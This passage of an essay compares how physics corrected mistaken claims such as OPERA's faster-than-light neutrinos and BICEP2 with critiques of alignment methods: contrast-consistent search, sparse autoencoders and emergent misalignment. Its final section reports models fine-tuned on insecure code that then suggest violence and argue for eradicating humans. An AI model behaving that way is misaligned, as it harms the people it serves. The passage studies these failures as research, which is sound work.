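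Even a physicist who suspected the connector might have dismissed it. According to Pierre Vilain, an OPERA member quoted in the MIT Press Reader, only "a very deep knowledge of the electronic chip" could explain the delay.

### What theory contributed

Amelino-Camelia recalls that physicists put the odds against OPERA at about ten thousand to one. He attributes odds of a thousand to one to experience alone, since he roughly estimates that only one in a thousand truly shocking results survives further checks. The rest came mainly from the conflict with other measurements. He describes experience as the smaller contribution, but odds multiply, so on his figures experience supplied a factor of 1,000 and the specific objections a factor of 10. These figures are only impressions, but they suggest that most physicists would have doubted OPERA almost as strongly without reading any of the theoretical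 papers.

Implausibility does not explain why the corrections were fast. BICEP2's claim agreed with a popular theory, and many physicists accepted it for weeks, yet its correction took about as long as OPERA's. Weber's claim seemed to require the galaxy to lose mass at an impossible rate, but it lasted about six years.

Theory helped more when it predicted another effect that physicists could look for. If neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by OPERA's margin, ICARUS should have seen millions of electron–positron pairs. If ordinary fusion had produced the heat reported in Utah, it should also have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. Physicists could therefore test both claims without repeating the original measurements.

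Relying on theory can also lead physicists to reject a true claim. Physics Today's *Skepticism versus open-mindedness* (2012) recalls that John Bardeen, a Nobel laureate, opposed the graduate student Brian Josephson's prediction that a supercurrent could pass through a thin insulating layer. Experiments proved Josephson right, and Bardeen withdrew his objections. All six claims examined here were false, so these cases make scepticism look more reliable than it is.

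### Rivals who were ready to check

In most of the cases, the correction took roughly as long as somebody needed to prepare a good test. ICARUS was already running when OPERA made its announcement, and CERN arranged the short pulses within weeks. Cold fusion cells fitted on a laboratory bench, so the first failed replications also came within weeks. Weber's rivals had to build detectors, which took two or three years. Hardly anyone in the West worked on polywater before 1969, and after that the claim lasted about two years.

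N-rays fit this pattern less well. Many laboratories had a dark room and could try the experiment at once, but the claim lasted about 18 months because failing to see a faint glow proved little. To correct a claim quickly, rivals need a test that they can run and that gives a clear result.

Competition also motivated the critics. According to The Conversation's *Failure in real science is good*, most of the complaints about BICEP2 came from scientists associated with its competitors and from theorists who preferred alternatives to inflation. Their motives were mixed, but other physicists could check their calculations. Bertolucci also credited the resolution of the OPERA result partly to cooperation between experiments that normally compete, CERN reported in June 2012.

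The tests were fast because they used equipment and data that already existed. Amelino-Camelia gives much of the credit to the internet, which let physicists publish and answer 200 papers in about the time a journal takes to review one. This probably did speed up the discussion, but the papers about OPERA did not find the fault, and physicists rejected cold fusion just as quickly in 1989, before the web existed.

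### Why the claimants gave way

It is partly circular to say that OPERA and BICEP2 were corrected quickly because the claimants helped. The correction time ends when the claimants concede, and people who help to correct an error have usually accepted that it may exist.

Sharing data shortened the search for the error, but it did not oblige the claimant to accept the result. OPERA's physicists gave LVD the times of their muons, and BICEP2's team gave Planck's team the details needed to filter the maps in the same way. Weber had also given a critic one of his tapes, and his group fixed the program within a week. Unlike the other two teams, though, he insisted that the corrected analysis still showed the signal.

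OPERA's physicists also had something to gain by finding the fault themselves. Replying to a reader of his blog in *Question to Laypersons*, Strassler (2012) wrote that the team had saved a lot of face by diagnosing and fixing its own mistake. This incentive is strongest when outsiders are about to find the answer anyway, as ICARUS was by early 2012, whereas Weber was under no comparable time pressure.

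Both teams also had work they could continue without their claims, which partly explains the speed of the corrections. OPERA's team could return to its search for tau neutrinos, and it reported its second tau neutrino at the same Kyoto conference where Bertolucci announced the end of the speed anomaly. BICEP2's physicists had built their telescope to look for gravitational waves, but they could publish an upper limit and continue the search with better equipment. Weber's whole programme, by contrast, depended on having detected something.

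However, Blondlot was a respected physicist before he reported N-rays, and Fleischmann had a distinguished career in electrochemistry before cold fusion, yet neither conceded. Scientists can also come to depend on a claim after announcing it. Within weeks of the Utah press conference, the state legislature voted five million dollars for cold fusion research, which gave the chemists far more to lose. A quick correction leaves less time for this to happen.

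The size of the team may matter as much as any of the six explanations. OPERA had about 180 members at 28 institutions, and several of the doubters led their own groups. Weber, Blondlot and Deryagin each directed the research behind their claims, so colleagues who disagreed could leave but not outvote them. In a large collaboration, some people with access to the equipment and data will have little personal stake in the claim.

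### Luck and missed warnings

Both teams announced their results before the decisive check. OPERA then repeated its measurement and got the same error, because the clock signal still passed through the bad connection. The team also split its data in several ways to look for hidden faults. In the team's final analysis, Adam and colleagues found a difference of 16.4 ± 15.8 nanoseconds between day and night, 15.6 ± 15.0 between summer and the other seasons, and 6.8 ± 16.6 between strong and weak proton bursts. These tests can reveal a fault that varies with temperature or beam strength, but not a clock that is always 73 nanoseconds late. BICEP2's jackknife tests missed the dust for the same reason.

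The muon data used to date OPERA's fault had been accumulating since 2007. Agafonova and colleagues explain that the two teams had originally compared their muons to study very large showers of cosmic rays. They were looking for separate muons hundreds of metres apart, and found single muons that had crossed both detectors. Nobody used these to check the clocks until OPERA suspected its fibre.

The comparison also relied on luck at LVD. Its physicists had measured their fibre delays in 2006 and 2007, as OPERA's had, and its three clocks happened to stay in step. If one of LVD's connectors had also slipped, physicists could have seen from the muons that something was wrong, but not in which detector.

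BICEP2's correction depended on data from Planck, a satellite that the European Space Agency launched in 2009 and switched off in October 2013. Planck had already mapped the dust before the BICEP2 announcement, so its team only had to finish processing the data.

Without Planck, the best test would have come from the Keck Array's 100 GHz receivers. Dust polarization is about 2.4 times weaker at that frequency than at 150 GHz, so its power is about 5.8 times lower. If dust had caused the whole excess, a signal that looked like r = 0.20 at 150 GHz would have looked like

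0.20 / 5.8 ≈ 0.035

at 100 GHz. That is a large difference, and one good season of data could probably have shown it. The team published its first results from the new frequency in October 2015, 19 months after the announcement, and its first from 220 GHz in October 2018. Without Planck, the correction would therefore probably have taken between one and a half and four and a half years. It might have taken longer still, since Flauger and colleagues would have had no Planck maps or slides with which to challenge the dust models.

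OPERA depended less on its neighbours, because its own physicists found the bad connection.

Ereditato and Autiero lost their posts over the episode. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, told Physics World that 55 per cent had voted against Ereditato. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, wrote that Autiero had left the collaboration, but Strassler says that the two men gave up only the leadership. The revised paper of July 2012 supports Strassler, since it lists both men as authors.

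Amelino-Camelia worries about the message this sends to young experimenters, who already find it hard to report results that contradict accepted theory. His concern is reasonable, but the votes followed months of tension and leaks, and members may have objected more to how the leaders handled the announcement than to the error itself. People outside the collaboration could not easily tell which it was. BICEP2's leaders kept their posts, although their announcement went much further beyond the evidence than OPERA's. The penalties did not match the overclaiming, so they probably taught others little except that reporting an anomaly is dangerous.

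### Announcing before the decisive check

Goodman gives some support to Ereditato's decision to announce first, suggesting that physicists might reach the truth more efficiently if they were quicker to share results they don't understand.

Amelino-Camelia has a stronger argument, which is about bias. OPERA settled its method before it knew the answer, and he fears that the episode will encourage teams to hold back surprising results while they search for errors. Suppose two laboratories each have a clock that is wrong by 60 nanoseconds. In one, the fault makes ordinary neutrinos appear faster than light. In the other, it hides a real effect of the same size, so the neutrinos appear to travel at the speed of light. If only surprising results trigger a search for errors, the first laboratory finds its fault, while the second publishes a wrong result. Over many experiments, the errors that remain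 will be those that make results agree with accepted theory.

Physics Today, however, considered the announcement premature because the team had not thoroughly checked its equipment. The fault was in equipment that only the team could examine. Strassler suspected that other tests had convinced OPERA's physicists that this part of the timing chain was sound. Given odds of a thousand to one, another month of measurements would have been a short delay.

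A fixed schedule of checks would satisfy both sides. If a team remeasures every delay at set intervals, and again before it learns the result, the amount of checking does not depend on whether the result is welcome. OPERA had not measured the delay in its fibre since 2007, so it would have broken such a rule whatever speed it found for the neutrinos.

Early announcement helps most when outsiders can do something the claimants can't. BICEP2's team could not measure the dust at high frequencies, so it had good reason to publish its excess and ask for help. It had much less reason to attribute the excess to gravitational waves, since it needed the same help to find out whether that was true. OPERA's team interpreted its result more cautiously, but it did not need outside help to check its fibre.

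Goodman thinks that if the preprint and seminar had gone ahead without CERN's press release, the scientific story would have been the same, with perhaps one article in The New York Times a few weeks later, and physics would have avoided the embarrassment. The MIT Press Reader doubts that the result could have stayed quiet, because rumours had spread on social media before the seminar. Amelino-Camelia recalls that blogs everywhere were discussing it a week beforehand. The press release made the story look more official, but it probably didn't make it famous.

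Goodman says nobody can estimate how much time physicists have lost pursuing mistaken results. Amelino-Camelia points to some benefits, including the evidence from the short pulses that OPERA's method of matching neutrinos to long bursts was reliable, so later experiments can use it with more confidence.

### Errors that attract no attention

Goodman was a member of MINOS, whose 2007 paper gave a neutrino speed almost two sigma above the speed of light. He admits he had not read the paper and did not know about the result until OPERA made it interesting. Some of OPERA's physicists knew about it because they were repeating the measurement with greater accuracy. The 2007 result may have been a fluctuation, but for four years hardly anyone had a reason to check.

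OPERA's announcement prompted MINOS to repeat its measurement, but the new result did not reach a journal until 2015. Goodman thinks this was partly because referees cared less once OPERA's anomaly had been explained, and partly because the physicists had other work.

A mistaken null result can be even harder to notice. In 1992 the team behind IMB, a detector in an Ohio salt mine, published a limit that excluded a range of values for neutrino oscillation. The real values turned out to lie inside that range. In the mid-1990s some physicists used the limit to argue for building new experiments with the detector too close to the beam's source, but longer distances were chosen. In 1999 some members of the IMB team suggested that the team had used a wrong model of how neutrinos interact, but the conference proceedings did not include the promised recalculation.

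Physicists did not compete to refute IMB, because it had reported nothing unusual. They discovered the error only when other experiments began to find oscillations in the range IMB had excluded. If the mistaken limit had agreed with accepted theory, they might never have looked for an error.

This makes the comparison of the six cases less reassuring. OPERA and BICEP2 attracted rivals, money and instrument time because their claims were extraordinary. A routine measurement with a 60-nanosecond error might have stayed in the literature for decades. The known cases also include only errors that somebody eventually found. They show that physicists can correct a famous mistake within a year, but not how quickly they correct ordinary ones.

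### Conditions that another field can check

Some of the advantages were circumstances that other fields cannot arrange, such as a second detector in the next hall, a beam that CERN could repeat on request, or a satellite that had already mapped the right part of the sky. Other fields may be able to build shared facilities, but this takes years and must begin before the disputed claim appears.

Habits are easier to copy. Researchers can date their calibrations, plant known signals in their tests, publish a measurement separately from its interpretation, and give rivals the data they need. They can also choose some unremarkable results for checking, since nobody will compete to refute them. Together, the circumstances and habits suggest seven conditions that one can look for in any field:

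- A group that did not make the claim can examine the same object without using the part under suspicion. It should be possible to name the group and the part.
- Outsiders can complete such a test within months, using equipment and data that already exist.
- The claim has a stated size and uncertainty, so that a rival can calculate how sensitive a test must be.
- Researchers who report finding nothing have first planted a known signal and shown that their method detects it.
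- Every calibration behind the claim has a published date, and someone has repeated it since the data were taken.
- The claimants have other work that can continue if the claim fails, and people who reported their own errors in the past kept their positions.
- Someone regularly rechecks ordinary results, including null results and those that agree with what the field expects.

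## Two alignment methods re-examined: contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders

Between 2022 and 2026, critics re-examined two widely admired methods for reading information out of language models. Both methods work on a model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes at each layer while it processes a text. As with BICEP2, the dispute in both cases was about what the results meant, and the critics found no broken instrument.

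### Reading answers from activations without labels

A language model learns to imitate text, so it can repeat a common misconception even if its network also encodes the right answer. Researchers use "knows" as shorthand when a model's network contains information that could support correct predictions. If they could read this information directly, they could catch falsehoods by comparing it with the model's output.

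The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Training one normally takes examples that people have labelled true or false, but people can't reliably label answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a five-step method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

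1. Write each yes–no question out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the final word.
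4. Use a probe to turn each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into that range.
5. Adjust the weights until a quantity called the loss is as small as possible.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for one pair is

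[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

and the method minimises its average over all pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half. Both terms are necessary, as these examples show.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
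|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and check whether the result is above one half. The loss does not determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so in their tests they scored both readings and kept the more accurate one. This used labels slightly and meant that no probe could score below 50 per cent.

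They tested the method with six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Typical variation between wordings of the prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Asking the model, with its answers adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no" | 67.2 | 6.1 |
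| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The most striking result came when the team put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. A footnote in the paper reports that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual. That makes the result weaker evidence that the model represented the truth internally while giving false answers.

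Burns and his co-authors acknowledged that they had not tested the method on models that actively lie. They were more confident about why it worked, arguing that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns suggested that such methods might one day recover beliefs that exceed human knowledge. That hope depended on few other features sharing truth's consistency properties, because nobody could check those beliefs directly.

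### Other features with the same loss

Doubts about contrast-consistent search appeared almost at once. In December 2022 Robert Huben suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. In March 2023 Fabien Roger built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, so the method had not singled out one. Burns replied that he agreed with most of Roger's findings and mainly disputed how to interpret them.

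In May, Scott Emmons pointed to a comparison in the original paper. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, had reached 70.1 per cent accuracy on the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. Its objective does not involve probabilities or negation, yet its accuracy was within about one point of CCS's. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore came from the contrast pairs, and very little from its loss.

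Farquhar, Varma and four colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research gave the most complete objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* on 15 December 2023, a year after the original paper. They proved that any feature that divides questions into two groups can have a perfect CCS loss, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

The proof starts with any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. Let p⁺ be that number and p⁻ be one minus it. The two always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. Here is the construction for four questions, using a rule that assigns 1 to questions beginning with "Is" and 0 to the rest.

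| Question | True answer | Probe for truth (p⁺, p⁻) | Probe for "Is" (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice cold? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero, but one answers every question correctly and the other gets half of them wrong. Four questions allow 16 patterns of answers, all with a loss of zero, so the loss can't distinguish the correct pattern from the others.

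A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe assigns a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The first term of the loss is 0.01 either way. The second term changes slightly, because the original formula favours probabilities near zero over those near one. With Farquhar and colleagues' correction for this, the whole loss stays the same, so one can reverse the answers to any chosen questions without affecting it.

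The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A real probe can only take a weighted sum of activations, so it may be unable to represent many rules. Training might still have favoured truth, but the loss itself could not be the reason. Whether CCS found truth depended on which feature was easiest to find, and only experiments could show that.

### Planted distractors

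Farquhar and colleagues took positive and negative film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each probe 50 times from different random starting points.

On the unmodified reviews, the unsupervised methods classified the sentiment well. On the modified ones, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance level. Many of the CCS probes instead identified with perfect accuracy whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Principal component analysis and a clustering method did the same. The activations still contained information about sentiment, and plots showed the reviews grouped mainly by final word and, within those groups, by sentiment.

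The result puzzled some readers because the same random word ends both halves of a pair, so a probe that responded only to "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss. To have a low loss, the probe must respond to a combination of label and word, with a high value for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" and a low value for the other two combinations. The team replied that the model seemed to represent this combination along its own direction, which they had seen in plots left out of the paper. Subtracting the averages does not remove this direction. Further normalisation might not help either, since a probe for sentiment has to detect the same sort of combination, between the answer and the review.

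A random word is unlikely to appear in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With another model, further trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her view several times before the effect was clear.

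In a third experiment, the team wrote in the prompt that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while performing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

These results show that the methods can detect a prominent feature other than the truth, but not that they had found Alice's beliefs. As the authors noted, a probe in the second experiment might only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end. The team also tried to show that CCS could find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

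The last test, which used no planted feature, asked questions designed around common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes noticeably more accurate. That instruction should have made little difference if the probes were detecting the model's knowledge. A user without an answer key would have no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

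The mistake resembles BICEP2's. A probe for truth would have a low loss, but so would a probe for "Banana", just as dust could produce the same pattern as gravitational waves. Cosmologists could use a second frequency to distinguish dust from gravitational waves, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an equivalent exists for knowledge. More consistency rules would exclude random words, but a fictional expert or a political movement can have beliefs that are as consistent as the truth. Representing such beliefs helps a model predict what people write, so the model probably represents many of them.

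### Where CCS stands

CCS was oversold rather than false. Nobody has overturned its accuracy figures, and the activations do contain information about truth that a probe can find. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the DeepMind critique, tested models trained to give false outputs in some contexts. Probes on their middle layers still tracked the truth in those contexts, whether or not they were fitted with labels. But the explanation of why CCS works failed, and this removed the reason to trust the method where nobody can check the answers.

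This makes the correction hard to date. Burns accepted much of the criticism within about four months, when he replied to Roger. Farquhar and colleagues thank him for comments on their drafts, so he had seen the theorems, but he may not have agreed with their conclusion. The critics were all outsiders, but they could test the method because Burns's team had published its code and used models that anyone could download. The proof required no model. The experiments on Chinchilla are harder to repeat because DeepMind had not released that model, but Farquhar's team also ran them on two public ones.

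Some problems appeared only when other researchers changed the conditions. Burns's team had always used datasets with equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, posted in August 2023, showed that the method could fail when the numbers were unequal. Balancing the answers requires some knowledge of what they are, so the method had depended on labels in another way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, adds that even CCS needs questions with clear positive and negative cases.

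Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises groups of similar activations separately to remove distracting features before training the probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) drops the probe and has the model label a set of examples. The model then repeatedly trains on part of the set and relabels the rest, until it can predict each label from the others.

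Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested many of these ideas on newer models from Meta in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When the prompt asked whether a political statement was true, most methods instead separated the statements by political leaning. The methods also had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the commands were safe. They did poorly even with the balanced set, and often worse with the others. When the team mixed school mathematics with political opinions, one method marked every liberal answer as correct. No method did reliably well on all the challenges.

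The paper behind that work, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that without correct answers to compare with, "failures could happen silently". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal still use the original interpretation in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, where they introduce CCS as a probe that reveals a model's latent beliefs, although they then test how robust those beliefs are.

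### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

CCS looks for one feature that the researcher has in mind, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of features. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one reveals little. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction among the activations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions.

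If x is the list of activations at some layer, the SAE calculates

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where W, D, b and c are numbers that it learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The list z gives the strength of each feature. It is usually several times longer than x, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the few features that are active. Training minimises

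‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activations, and the second is a penalty on using features. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A common variant drops the penalty and instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries in z, setting the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies SAEs of this kind to a model trained on neural recordings.

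Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4. An SAE could reconstruct them with two features, one for each neuron, for a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. It could also produce the same reconstruction with a single feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, for a penalty of only 5λ. If that combination occurs often in the data, the SAE will learn it as one feature.

Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with the help of another language model. The title of an influential early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), sums up the claim. In May 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model then mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. That August, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released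 Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its public Gemma 2 models.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective favors features that are rarely active and good at rebuilding the model's activations, without measuring whether they match the model's concepts. Features that do match should have both properties, but other features may have them too. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in CCS.

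### Three tests in 2025

Gemma Scope let outsiders test SAEs without training their own. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford published *AxBench*, which compared SAEs with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts taken from the SAE features' existing labels.

One task, steering, was to make a model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model graded whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. The other task, detection, was to recognise which texts contained the concept. One of the best methods used the difference between the average activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it as a probe. The SAEs were not competitive on either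 task.

The comparison was inherently uneven. The simple detection methods learned from examples with and without the concept, while the standard SAE method relied on a feature that somebody had already labelled, perhaps wrongly. The comparison fairly tested whether someone who wants to steer or detect a known concept should use an SAE, but it tested less directly whether the features are real.

Thomas Heap and colleagues tested a common measure of how interpretable SAE features are. One language model describes a feature from example texts. A model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of the predictions. Heap's team trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on networks with random weights, and the average scores were similar.

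A random network has had no training, so its features can't be concepts it learned. They can still be easy to describe, because the input text has structure and even a random network passes on information about the current word. Heap's test is the same kind of control the IBM group used when it ran its gravitational-wave recorder without the cylinder. The paper's first title said that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), places the fault more precisely in the scoring. The result shows that a good average score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything a model learned, but it does not show that SAEs trained on real models find nothing.

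The third test came from the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, which had good reason to want SAEs to work. In March 2025 the team reported on trying to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. It compared classifiers built on a few SAE features with ordinary probes trained directly on the activations, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. The ordinary probes did better and needed less compute. Training new SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but keep them as one tool among several.

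DeepMind's announcement was the closest thing to an acceptance by claimants. It came seven months after the team released Gemma Scope and about two months after AxBench, when the first influential SAE papers on language models were about 18 months old. But DeepMind was only one of many groups using the method, and the others did not have to follow its change of priorities.

### Known and unknown concepts

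Kenny Peng and colleagues answered in June 2025 that the negative results concerned concepts the researchers already had in mind. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe, but one who wants to know why certain headlines attract more readers doesn't know what examples to collect. An SAE can supply candidate features, and the researcher can check which are more common in the popular headlines.

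This reply works for many uses, because the researcher can test each candidate feature by other means. The feature then only has to be a useful suggestion, and it hardly matters whether the model represents the concept in that way. The reply is weaker for finding out whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend, because the researcher then also needs to know what it means when no suspicious feature appears.

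*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. If the same holds for real models, an SAE could appear to reconstruct the activations well while missing most of the features in them. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, so these percentages may not apply to them.

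They also trained SAEs on real activations with either the feature directions or the pattern of feature activation fixed at random. A fully trained SAE should do much better than these partly random ones.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property of the text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
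| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences suggest that the usual scores don't show whether an SAE has learned the right features. Like Heap's result, they are stronger evidence against the tests than against the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They found that SAEs steered models almost as well as LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, when the researchers used labelled data to select and name the features. Poor feature selection therefore explains part of the bad result in 2025. But this method needs supervision, and the main attraction of SAEs had been that they did not. Prompting had also done better than fine-tuning in AxBench, so coming close to LoRA does not make SAEs the best choice.

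Whether SAE features are reproducible is still in dispute. Several groups have reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". If two SAEs rebuild the activations equally well with different features, at most one of the two sets can match the model's own features.

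SAEs were also oversold. They do produce features that people can describe, and changing those features can change what a model writes. But researchers have not shown that the features are the units in which the model works, or that using them beats simpler methods when the concept is already known. Sam Marks, who has worked on SAEs at Anthropic, made a similar concession in an online discussion. He said he had always treated them as a tool that does "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms, but agreed that many others had expected more and probably had "a big update to make". He also guessed that only about 35 per cent of the value of interpretability would come from finding problems that nobody had anticipated. Researchers who put that share higher have more reason to keep working on SAEs.

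## Whether alignment research has the same habits

Outsiders could test contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders because researchers had published the code or the models. They can test only some of the other prominent results in alignment research, depending largely on who owns the model.

### Emergent misalignment and its replications

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly and arguments for eradicating humans. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Other groups have since produced it with bad medical advice, with training that rewards cheating, and even with data that looks harmless,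 such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

OpenAI does not release GPT-4o itself, but customers could pay to fine-tune it on their own examples, so outsiders could repeat the experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did so in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and saw the effect again. Misalignment rose on all six of their tests, by 23 percentage points on the deception test.

They then tried 12 open models, which anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, using different random starting points. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code one.

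| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | No effect | No effect |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B as consistently misaligned, because only their differences were statistically significant in both runs. This rule makes the effect look rarer than the scores suggest. In the first run, the difference was 0.99 for Llama and 1.02 for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's was significant. Five of the 12 models showed the effect at least once.

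Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. The calculation includes GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

The link with model size helps to explain why studies of smaller models had found so little. In 2025 Dickson tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they gave misaligned answers well under 1 per cent of the time, though this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Another group found no effect after training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, but the model gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on medical data. Anyone could vary the model's size or training data to see whether the effect changed, whereas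 nobody could easily check when defenders of cold fusion blamed the palladium for failed cells.

The replication also reduced the original claim. Betley's team had measured GPT-4o with eight questions that it picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Weber's critics suspected that he had chosen his thresholds in a similar way. But Levine's random numbers contained no signal, whereas emergent misalignment still appeared on the registered questions.

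Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model at intervals during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the insecure-code skill and did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. They conclude that the effect comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping training sooner.

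The evidence for this is mixed. Each copy produced only 720 completions, so a small but real difference could fail to be statistically significant. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the secure-code version, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have prevented the misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen.

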